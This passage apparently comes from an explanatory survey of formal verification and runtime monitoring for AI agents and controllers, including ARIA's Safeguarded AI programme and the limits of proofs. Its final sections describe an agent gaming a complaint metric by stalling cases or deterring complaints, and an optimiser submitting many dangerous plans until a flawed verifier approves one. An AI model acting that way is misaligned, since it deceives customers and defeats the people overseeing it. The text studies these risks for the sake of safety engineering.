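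Driving needs so much data because the abstract state rarely changes from one control cycle to the next. Suppose that in each cycle, a car in some state has a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving to a safe state and the same chance of colliding. The chance of an eventual collision is then 50%. Overestimating the per-cycle chance of a collision by just 1 in 100,000 raises the computed chance of an eventual collision to 67%, and underestimating it by the same amount lowers the result to zero.

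### What can make the model wrong

The guarantee covers errors from having too few runs. It assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recordings.

#### Hidden history

In the stove example, the model gives the same 81.8% chance of staying safe while the robot is away, whether it has been gone for one minute or nine. The three atoms don't record how long the robot has been gone, which is the fact that matters most. More recordings would not help, but an atom for "away for at least five minutes" would. ProbGuard tracks time in a similar way for traffic rules with deadlines. An automaton counts down the control cycles left to comply, and the monitor pairs the automaton's state with the chain's.

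*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) includes more history in the state. Its monitor watches for sequences of harmless-looking steps that end in a data leak, as when an agent reads customer records, writes a summary and emails both to an outsider. The state records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far and the most powerful tool it has used. A program sorts these states into five levels of risk, from "safe" to "violated", and learns a Markov chain over the levels from 285 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet.

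Using the previous level as well as the current one raised the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that the next level depends only on the current one. But adding the previous level to the monitor did not improve its performance on 72 test runs. Both versions caught 94.7% of violations and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. The version without the previous level gave 3.7 steps' warning on average.

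The chain has no state for a finished task, so it gives every agent a 100% chance of eventually violating the rules. The monitor therefore uses the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps.

#### A different task or agent

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every risk level. A chain learned from one kind of task would therefore be badly wrong for another, and the monitor uses a separate chain for each.

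This difference may also explain most of the monitor's success. Across all 357 runs, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of other tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor did about as well, so the test provides little evidence that the monitor can tell a dangerous run from a safe one within the same kind of task.

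Replacing the language model can change the probabilities too. A new model may turn off the stove more reliably or take on more errands at once, and nobody can tell which from the old recordings.

#### The monitor's own interventions

ProbGuard learns its chain from recordings of an agent without a monitor. Once an alert has changed the prompt, the agent may behave differently, and the chain no longer describes it. If a new chain is learned from monitored runs and the alerts work, those runs will contain few violations. The new chain will then give a low risk estimate, and the monitor will stop sending the alerts that kept the risk low.

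### Choosing an alarm threshold

If the probabilities were accurate, the threshold would follow from the costs. Suppose having a person review a refund costs the retailer £2 and a wrongful payment costs £40. If review catches every wrongful payment, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of one exceeds 5%, so the threshold on the probability of staying safe is 0.95.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common violations are. More than half of Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs contained a violation. If only 1% of runs in actual use did, a monitor with the same detection and false-alarm rates would, over 10,000 runs, catch 95 of the 100 violations and raise about 1,170 false alarms. About one alarm in 13 would be real, and staff might start to ignore the alarms.

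When the probabilities are doubtful, engineers can set the threshold using held-out runs, which played no part in building the monitor. For example, they might record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 90th smallest of these scores. The highest score in a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

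*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates its detector on whole runs, using the highest score in each. If it instead limited false alarms to 5% at each step and the steps were independent, a successful run of 50 steps would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. Steps in a real run are not independent, which is another reason for calibrating on whole runs.

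A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms but catches no violations. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested 48 versions of a monitor for language-model agents with a false-alarm limit of 10%, and 25 of them never raised an alarm. For those versions, so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that raising an alarm even at that level would have exceeded the limit. The clearest success came on a customer-service benchmark, where one version caught 83.7% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.8% of successful runs.

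*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for models that control robots from images and instructions. It selects a threshold only if that threshold keeps both false alarms and missed or late warnings within set limits. If no candidate passes, engineers know that the monitor isn't good enough.

### A margin for error from held-out runs

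Ranking held-out runs in this way is the basis of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to calculate a margin that holds with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to signal temporal logic. Its monitor can use any program that predicts how a run will continue, so it doesn't need a Markov chain. The monitor then computes the robustness score of the predicted run.

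Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 2 metres from people for the next two seconds. The engineers take 200 held-out runs and subtract the actual score from the predicted score in each. A positive difference means that the prediction was too optimistic. For a 5% chance of error, they sort the differences and take number ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191 from the smallest. Say that it is 0.4 metres. This is the margin *C*, and the guarantee is:

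`P( actual score >= predicted score - C ) >= 0.95`

If the predicted closest approach is 2.6 metres, the predicted score is 0.6. Subtracting the margin leaves 0.2, so the monitor lets the robot continue. If the predicted closest approach is 2.3 metres, the result is −0.1 and the robot should slow down.

The guarantee requires the new run and the held-out runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 errors, so it is within the margin with probability at least 191/201, or 95.02%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is inaccurate or is a neural network that nobody understands, although inaccurate predictions make the margin wider.

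The 95% is an average over all runs and all possible held-out sets, so the error rate among the runs the monitor clears can be higher than 5%. In 1,000 runs, about 50 may have errors larger than the margin. If the monitor clears only 200 runs, all 50 could be among them, and a quarter of the cleared runs could violate the rule. The method also needs at least 19 held-out runs for a 5% chance of error and at least 999,999 for a one-in-a-million chance.

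Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude, and on two neural controllers that kept a simulated car in its lane. Every F-16 flight that the monitor cleared stayed above the minimum, and 96 of 100 prediction errors were within the margin. For the car, between 92 and 98 of 100 errors were within it, depending on the controller and the rule. The result of 92 is below the target of 95, but chance could explain the difference. They used the same predictor for both driving rules because a new rule requires only a new margin.

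A second version of the method puts a margin around the predicted state at each future step and takes the worst case. This shows which part of a formula is at risk, but it requires dividing the 5% among the steps. With 200 steps, the method needs at least 3,999 held-out runs. The F-16 study had 5,680, while the car study had only 200 and used only the first version.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if the robot moves to a busier warehouse. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the conditions that can change for a vehicle. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot, adds worn hardware, drifting sensors and different operators. It also states that its guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026)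 describes exchangeability as approximately true for tasks absent from the held-out runs, because risk scores in successful runs looked similar on old and new tasks.

One remedy is to weight the held-out runs to match deployment conditions. If 10% of them are foggy but 40% of deployment runs are, each foggy run should get a weight of 4 and each clear run a weight of 2/3. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate such weights from a small set of runs collected in deployment.

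Another remedy is to widen the margin, as *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) does. If the change can alter the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, the warehouse engineers can aim for 98% on the held-out runs, using the 197th smallest difference instead of the 191st, and still have 95% after the change. Both remedies require an estimate of how much conditions have changed. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of estimating this has held back the practical use of these methods, especially when the data have many dimensions.

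The monitored system can also cause the change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that adding a safety margin changes how a vehicle drives, which changes how other road users react, so the data used to set the margin no longer apply. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They wanted the pedestrian's path to stay inside a predicted region 90% of the time. With a margin calibrated once, this share fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after each change to the car's policy, the share still fell to nearly zero early on, because each new margin was based on the pedestrian's response to the previous policy.

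Their solution recalibrates and then adds an allowance for the next change:

`next margin = measured margin + sensitivity * change in policy`

The sensitivity bounds how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's commands. With this allowance, coverage stayed at the 90% target. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar offset for controllers based on barrier and Lyapunov functions.

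In a second simulation, with drones, every method avoided all collisions, even those without the allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so changes in the controlled drone's policy hardly affected their behaviour. The allowance matters most when others react strongly, which is also when their sensitivity is hardest to bound. The researchers could calculate the pedestrian's sensitivity because they had programmed its behaviour, but a retailer has no such bound for fraudsters.

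## Putting models, requirements and proofs in one language

Most of the tools described so far each work with one kind of model. PRISM reads Markov models, VNN-LIB describes neural networks, and signal temporal logic concerns measured quantities. A single system may need all of them. Suppose a neural network decides when to charge or discharge a large battery to keep a power grid's frequency close to 50 hertz, while a human operator switches power lines in and out. Engineers describe the grid with differential equations, the network as a function on lists of numbers, and the operator as a set of possible choices. All three affect whether the frequency stays within its limits, so a proof has to combine facts from models that share no notation. A unit error in translating between them can make the conclusion false even if each separate proof is correct.

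The main attempt at a common language is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA. Its first director, David Dalrymple, was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the original plan followed that paper closely. People and AI systems would write a world model and a specification together. AI would then propose a controller and a certificate, and a small program would check the certificate. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because other AI agents would act only within the limits it had verified.

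### What the language had to do

In April 2024 ARIA invited researchers to work towards a language for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. The list below gives ARIA's main demands, with illustrations from the battery example.

| Demand | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Combined uncertainty | One model can contain chance, free choices and processes with no defined result | Random demand, an unpredictable operator and a calculation that may never finish |
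| Composition of unlike models | Models of different kinds can alternate, run side by side or feed into one another | The network's output becomes an input to the grid's equations |
| Sound abstraction | The language can state and prove that a simple model covers everything a detailed one can do | Three temperature bands replace a power line's exact temperature |
| Checkable certificates | At least two kinds of certificate, with room for more | A solver's proof for the network and a supermartingale for random demand |
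| Version control | A small change to one part requires only small changes to the whole model and its proofs | Engineers replace the battery without redoing the proofs about the grid |

For the first demand, ARIA suggested credal sets as a starting point. It also listed more than twenty kinds of model that the language should ideally represent, from Petri nets (diagrams in which tokens move between places) to probabilistic programs that include language models. The language was to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. A network of that size is slightly smaller than the largest in the 2026 verification competition and has about one ten-thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K2.

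ARIA cared more that the language could describe a system briefly than that a computer could analyse it quickly. A common language would therefore make a proof about the battery easier to state, but finding the proof might still take too long.

### Composition: making the guarantees fit

In an example with invented numbers, the grid's deviation from 50 hertz changes each second by the battery's correction plus any disturbance. The deviation must never exceed 0.2 hertz in either direction. Each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does.

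| Part | Usual model | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Differential equations | The correction leaves a deviation of at most 0.1, and disturbances add at most 0.1 | The next deviation is at most 0.2 |
| Neural controller | Function on numbers | The present deviation is at most 0.2 | The correction leaves a deviation of at most 0.1 |
| Operator | Set of allowed choices | Nothing | Switching adds at most 0.04 |
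| Consumers | Random process | Nothing | Changes in demand add at most 0.06 |

Every assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees, since 0.04 and 0.06 add up to 0.1. The argument is valid even though the grid and the controller rely on each other, because the controller needs only the present deviation to be small, while the grid's guarantee is about the next one. If the deviation starts within 0.2, it is still within 0.2 a second later, and so on for as long as the guarantees hold.

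Pnueli introduced this style of proof, called assume-guarantee reasoning, for ordinary programs. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), funded by ARIA, gives a general version. Engineers first prove that if a part is in a safe state and its inputs meet its assumption, its next state is also safe. They also prove that the part's output meets its guarantee in every safe state. They then check the wiring, which determines which outputs feed which inputs. Under that wiring, the parts' guarantees and any assumption about the outside world must together imply each part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. If every part and the wiring pass, the same two facts hold for the assembled system.

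The same rule covers simple state machines, partially observable Markov processes and differential equations. The paper supplies the algebra and leaves practical tools to later work.

The rule also shows how version control would work for proofs. If engineers retrain the network, they need to re-verify only the controller's row. If a new procedure lets the operator add 0.05, the disturbances can total 0.11 and the wiring check fails. ARIA wants its software to store models and proofs in one database, accept a change only with the proofs it requires, and identify the violated constraint when two people's changes conflict.

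Nobody can guarantee that demand never jumps by more than 0.06, but records might support a probability of at least 99.9% that every jump in a given hour stays within that limit. If the whole system starts within 0.2 hertz, it then meets its requirement for that hour with at least the same probability.

Suppose instead that the grid has two backup batteries and each fails in one hour out of a thousand. Both fail in one hour out of a million if the failures are independent, but in one hour out of a thousand if the same storms cause them. Capucci and Myers suggest putting random systems side by side using the usual rule, which treats the systems as independent. The modeller therefore has to add the storm as a further part that affects both batteries, and the language cannot detect when that part is missing.

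### Sound abstraction: simplifying without losing a danger

A simple model is a sound abstraction of a detailed one if every behaviour of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simple one. Anything engineers prove safe in the simple model is then safe in the detailed one too.

Suppose a power line overheats at 80 degrees and its temperature rises by at most 15 degrees a minute. An engineer can replace the detailed model's infinitely many temperatures with three states: *cool* (below 60), *warm* (60 to just under 80) and *hot* (80 or more). If the line is checked once a minute, a *cool* line can reach at most 75 degrees by the next check, so it must register as *warm* before it becomes *hot*. The operator of a cool line will therefore always get at least one warning before it overheats, and proving this only requires checking the three states.

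The abstraction is sound because it includes every transition the line can make. An engineer who built it from last year's readings might leave out the transition from *warm* to *hot* because it never occurred in them. It would then be possible to prove in the model that a cool line never overheats, but the proof would not be valid for the real line.

A sound abstraction can also be too crude to prove something true. A line at 61 degrees will not overheat within the next minute, since it can reach at most 76. This cannot be proved in the three-state model because 61 and 79 degrees are both *warm*. Splitting *warm* at 65 degrees solves the problem but adds a fourth state.

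Capucci and Myers prove a second rule for carrying a guarantee from a simple model back to the detailed one. Under this rule, a detailed state counts as safe if the corresponding simple state is safe. In 2024 ARIA also asked for approximation, which allows two models to differ by a bounded amount. If a simulation's temperatures are always within 2 degrees of the real ones, engineers can show that the real temperatures stay below 80 by proving that the simulated ones stay below 78.

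### The case for category theory

ARIA has mainly backed category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining successive arrows into one. The objects might be data types, and the arrows might be programs that turn one type into another. Anything mathematicians prove from the rules for arrows alone holds in every category.

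This generality is attractive when engineers disagree about basic concepts. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, remark that no one can quite agree on what a "system" is, and that people shouldn't have to. They require only a few definitions for each kind of model, such as what an interface is, how interfaces connect, and when one system simplifies another. These definitions exist for Petri nets, differential equations and Markov decision processes.

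One framework uses a structure with two kinds of arrow, one for connecting systems and one for comparing them. Earlier frameworks mostly handled only one of these well. With both, engineers can simplify each part separately, connect the simplified parts, and know that the result is a simplification of the whole, provided the simplifications agree at the interfaces. For example, a system with 20 parts of 1,000 states each has 10<sup>60</sup> states. If each part can be reduced to three states, the simplified system has about 3.5 billion, which a model checker might manage.

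The theory does not supply the simplifications, though, or a proof that the network's correction leaves a deviation of at most 0.1. Libkind and Myers also accept that the behaviour of the parts does not always determine the behaviour of the whole. In practice, power engineers would have to audit a grid model, and few of them know any category theory. ARIA anticipated this and offered to fund people who make videos and tutorials about the more arcane concepts.

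### Other starting points

ARIA also funds researchers who don't start from category theory, although several of them use it. Sam Staton's project builds on probabilistic programming, as in the language by Liell-Cock and Staton. Writing a model as code is closer to how engineers already work. But code describes how to generate a run, and it may be hard to tell from two programs whether one is a sound abstraction of the other.

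In a quantitative logic, formulas have numerical values, like the robustness scores of signal temporal logic, instead of being only true or false. Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who helped create the Vehicle language, lead a project on such a logic for machine learning. The same formula could serve as a penalty during training and as the property to verify afterwards. But a natural way of scoring "and" or "if … then" for training may not follow the ordinary laws of logic, so a good score need not mean that the property holds.

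Event structures, the subject of Alex Kavvos's project, specify which events must come before others and which exclude each other, and leave unrelated events unordered. If ten substations each act once and independently, a model based on traces has to include 3,628,800 possible orders, while an event structure has just ten unordered events. This would also help with the sub-agents whose log entries could appear in more than one reasonable order. The basic theory doesn't include numbers such as temperatures and probabilities, so these have to be added.

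For many language-model agents, a much smaller language may be enough. *MANTRA* (2026) defines one for generating tests of whether agents comply with policies. A model lists some typed variables and gives each tool a condition that must hold before a call and another that holds afterwards. A refund tool could look like this:

```
(model
  (var verified Bool)
  (var paid Bool)
  (transition pay
    (params)
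    (pre verified (not paid))
    (post (next paid))))
```

The agent may pay for an item only if the item is verified and not yet paid for, and after the payment call the item counts as paid for. Solvers can already reason about such rules. However, the language cannot express probabilities, such as how often the warehouse passes a broken lamp.

### What exists so far

ARIA funded 22 projects on the theory, of which seven were closed and 15 active by September 2026, according to its *Funded projects*. Their published work is mostly mathematics and prototypes, such as the composition rules above. In one applied project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of their processes, ARIA reports.

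The reference definition of the languages has not appeared. In 2024 ARIA planned it as a single dissertation-length document with one lead author, scheduled for a funding phase ending in September 2026. That month, ARIA's project list still described it as an "intended output". The wording could be out of date, but the programme's May 2026 thesis also presents the definition as an aim. Without it, nobody can yet test whether one language meets all the demands, and the strands described above remain separate proposals.

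### The change of course

The original programme included £18 million for machine learning, which ARIA intended to give to a single organisation to train AI systems to write world models, search for proofs and produce controllers that could be certified. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded Dalrymple's expectations, and many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to emerge without it. ARIA moved the £18 million to the language and its tools, and set out the new plan in full in May 2026.

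The reasoning is persuasive for writing models and searching for proofs, where general-purpose AI models have improved quickly. It is weaker for the third task, training controllers with provably safe backup systems. A language model does not become easier to certify as it gets better at proving theorems, and companies have no obvious commercial reason to train such controllers.

The gatekeeper became less central to the programme for political reasons. ARIA had intended the programme to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. By 2026, it considered timely international agreement on this less likely. According to its programme page, ARIA also concluded that it had been wrong to hypothesise that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. A safe way to deploy AI does little good if people can get the same AI without it. The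 agency therefore turned to making society more resilient to AI, and dropped a planned round of funding for applications such as energy networks. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

Work on applications now starts with cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Under the call's rules, each team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent team then spends a week trying to break it, and another week is spent reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The software is attacked even after it is verified because a proof shows only that it meets its specification, which may be incomplete or overlook a route of attack.

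This considerably narrows the work of specifying AI behaviour, because most of the systems to be verified are ordinary programs. AI writes the proofs, and attackers' use of AI creates much of the threat. ARIA makes these programs easier to specify by considering only attacks that arrive as "bits through wires", so engineers need to model the code and the machine it runs on, but not the people who use it. ARIA estimates that such attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve phishing, other forms of deception or compromised suppliers.

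The narrower aim is still directly useful for AI agents, and one of the funded targets is software to contain them. Like the program that blocks unverified payments, a verified container provides a guarantee that holds whatever the model does. It can stop an agent from reaching the payment system by an unapproved route. It does not check whether the refunds the agent makes by the approved route are justified, because that depends on facts about lamps and customers.

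### If proofs become cheap

The revised programme assumes that AI will make proofs easy to produce. People would no longer need to read them, because a small checker can verify a proof regardless of who or what found it. People would still have to audit the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

Proofs have taken a lot of work. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. AI is quickly reducing that work. On a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cites, off-the-shelf language models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how, in 2026, a general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs rewrote the widely used compression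 library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

As further support, Ammann points to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose Lean proofs were good enough for a silver medal at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems can be stated in a few lines, using definitions that mathematicians have long agreed on.

A power grid has no such agreed statement. The proof about the battery assumes that disturbances add at most 0.1 hertz. If a large power station fails and adds 0.3 hertz, the proof is still correct, but the frequency is outside its limits. Finding out how large disturbances can be requires measurements and knowledge of the equipment, which a better theorem prover doesn't provide.

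The zlib proof avoids this difficulty because it concerns only a program and its data, both of which Lean can define exactly. A proof about flowing water would establish what follows from the equations of fluid flow, but we would still need observations to find out how well those equations fit a particular river or pipe.

Proofs are also not becoming easy to produce for every system. AI can search for a proof only after somebody has defined exactly what the system does. ARIA notes that for many processors, the only definition is hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, which manufacturers may interpret differently. With large neural networks, the property to be proved may be false, or nobody may be able to state it, and faster search solves neither problem.

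Gaps in specifications become more dangerous as proofs become easier to produce. Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. But it covers only the property as written. The property that AI proved for zlib would also hold for a program that leaves every file at its original size, and it does not cover damaged files that the compressor never produced. An AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof may find one that meets the specification but not its purpose.

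AI could help people to audit specifications too. ARIA is funding interfaces that would show edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, like the runs that separate two readings of "confirm before paying". But no small trusted program can check the result. A proof checker rejects a false proof written by an AI system, but a person has to notice if the system leaves a dangerous case out of a world model. ARIA therefore lists as an open question how far frontier models will remain aligned and reliable enough to help.

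The amount of auditing could also grow quickly. If AI agents can certify a hundred components a week, people will have to read a hundred specifications a week, along with the assumptions that connect them. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment struggled to judge what a specification allowed even in a simple grid game.

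## Judging what a formal guarantee is worth

Suppose a vendor offers the retailer a "formally verified" refund agent. The vendor may have proved that a small program blocks every payment without a recorded pass, that the agent's software never crashes, or that a four-state model of the agent rarely pays wrongly. To find out which, the retailer can ask six questions. Their order matters because nobody can judge an assumption before knowing which property it supports.

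| Question | An answer that tells the retailer little | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | "The agent" | The program between the agent and the payment tool, in the version now running |
| Which property? | "It is safe" | No payment call for an item without an earlier recorded pass for that item |
| Which model? | "A realistic simulation" | None for the payment rule; the four-state chain for the rate of wrongful payments |
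| Which assumptions? | "The standard ones" | The agent cannot edit the warehouse record or move money by another route |
| Who checked the proof? | "Our engineers" | The retailer's own staff, with a separate checker |
| What happens when an assumption fails? | "It won't" | Payments stop and a person takes over the open cases |

A guarantee about one part of a system does not cover the whole. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the physics of the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect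 software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

A small proof checker removes the need to trust whoever found a proof, but it accepts anything declared as an axiom. A proof that the agent never pays wrongly might rest on the axiom that inspectors never make mistakes. Proof assistants such as Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and the retailer should read that list. Many model checkers and neural-network verifiers produce no proof that others can check, so their users have to trust the tool.

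For the last question, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup when they appear. In their self-driving example, the car must meet a full specification in the conditions that engineers modelled and a smaller core specification everywhere else. Similarly, the retailer can stop automatic payments the day the share of disputed warehouse records jumps from 2% to 6%. But a monitor can detect only problems that show up in the data it records. If fraudsters learn to get bricks past the inspection, the records will look normal until somebody opens the boxes again.

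### When the model is wrong

If an environment model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved in it may carry over to only about 37% of 1,000-step runs. For the guarantee to carry over to 99% of those runs, the retailer would need a model that is wrong at most about once in 100,000 steps.

The 37% is a lower bound, since many errors in a model do no harm. It also depends on the chance of an error staying at or below 0.1% at each step, whatever happened before; an average of 0.1% is not enough. If the model is wrong at every step of one run in 1,000 and right in all the others, the average error is 0.1% and the guarantee carries over to 99.9% of runs. If every 1,000-step run contains one error, the average is the same but the guarantee may carry over to none. The retailer should therefore ask how the errors are distributed as well as how common they are.

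Model error also limits how small a risk can be proved. The worst case for the refund chain was a 1.62% chance of a wrongful payment. If the chain is wrong at some point in up to 1% of cases, the retailer can claim only that the risk is at most 2.62%. A limit of one in a million over 1,000 steps would require a model that is wrong less than about once in a billion steps, and confirming that by observation would take about 3 billion steps without an error. For dangers this rare, engineers instead need a conservative model that includes everything that could happen and probably much that could not.

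Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. With the same 0.1% error rate, a guarantee carries over from the model to the world in at least 90% of 100-step runs. But ten such runs in a row bring the figure back down to 37%, unless someone checks the model against the world and corrects it between runs.

### Can anyone model the dangers that matter most?

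Dickson argues that formal verification will not give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, so at best they cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, where formal methods are useful, but nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. The worst threats also involve human bodies and minds, which are much harder to model than traffic.

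In the main example, DNA synthesis, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that checks whether the risk of harmful use of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating the virus and the person for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would need 1.4 million petabytes.

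In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, makes the more general objection that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why, but supports formal verification as one method among several and objects to exaggerated claims for it.

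A comment under Dickson's essay calls the DNA argument a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose something much narrower, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that refuses every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, and engineers could plausibly prove that it works. It would still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. The paper's broader proposal, a limit on harm, would cover that sequence too, but no one knows how to build the model it requires, and Dickson's objection to it stands.

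Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that a model exposes assumptions that any approach has to make, so regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can in other safety-critical industries. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers' models of bridges are approximations too, so a model can be useful without being perfect. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that face opponents such as fraudsters, who look for mistakes in the model.

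People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dickson considers a guarantee that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. The developer cannot know whether a reply will end up in a political speech or a stranger's inbox, and even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context. Dalrymple and colleagues propose requiring a guarantee to hold for every possible human behaviour. This works for payments but not for persuasion, because if a reader may do anything with a message, every message leads to harm in the worst case, and only a chatbot that says nothing would meet the guarantee. To allow any messages, engineers would have to rule out some reactions, which requires a theory of human behaviour that they don't have. Societies also change in response to AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, but they have no method for guaranteeing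 its effects on what people believe.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs but would not help with the modelling that comes before them until it was too late. That now looks too pessimistic about AI's ability to write models, since language models already draft usable driving scenarios from collision reports. But however good a language model is, the retailer can only measure how often tired inspectors pass a broken lamp by having somebody reopen the parcels.

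Dickson's final objection is that a proof is hard to tie to a particular machine. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that certificates will let rivals, including states, verify each other's AI systems with little trust. But somebody using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the model replying is the certified one. Even an inspector with physical access to the machine would have to rule out hidden circuits and manufacturing defects. The paper's answer is to build systems from simple hardware modules that reveal tampering, for example by erasing their secret keys when opened. This would help only with hardware designed that way from the start, not with existing data centres, and users would still have to trust the factory.

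### Harms that nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the harms in the specification. The usual response to this limit is to forbid everything the specification does not expressly allow. Barke and Murali, for example, suggest permissions that confine an agent to reading and answering emails.

The retailer could allow its agent only to look up orders, query the warehouse, pay for items with a recorded pass, and reply to the customer. This rules out store credit for an unchecked lamp, but the agent can still do harm with an allowed action, for instance by including another customer's address in a reply. The retailer could restrict replies to data from the customer's own order, but each such refinement requires somebody to foresee a harm, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. A strict list also blocks useful work that nobody foresaw, such as filing a claim with the courier for a damaged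 parcel.

The retailer can judge such a list by asking how much damage a malicious employee could do using only the allowed actions. If the employee could do very little damage, the guarantee is worth a lot, whatever the agent's intentions.

### Meeting the letter of the specification

Suppose the retailer wants satisfied customers and specifies that at least 95% of customers whose cases have closed must not complain within 14 days. The agent could meet this specification by handling cases well, but also by keeping difficult cases open forever or by telling customers that complaining will delay their refunds. A verifier that checks only the specification would accept all three plans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Dalrymple and colleagues quote as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

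More capable agents make the problem worse. If one plan in 10,000 exploits a gap in the specification and scores better than any plan that doesn't, an agent that considers ten plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. An agent that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because it scores best. A specification that has worked for years can therefore fail when the retailer installs a more capable agent.

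Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a specification may have to be very accurate if a strong optimiser is to work under it. They favour specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, but these help only if the agent finds an honest plan before a deceptive one, and deceiving customers may be easier than serving them well. Several specifications could be used at once, so that an exploit would have to satisfy all of them, and AI systems could criticise specifications. These measures would help, but none would show whether any gaps remain. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also need a formal statement of what the system should optimise.

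An optimiser can exploit the environment model in the same way. Suppose errors in the model lead the verifier to approve one in 1,000 dangerous plans. An AI system that submits one dangerous plan has a 0.1% chance of approval. If it submits 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63%. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is a poor guide to plans selected because the verifier accepted them. Engineers should at least count the rejected plans and stop the system if there are too many.

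### What is different about learned systems

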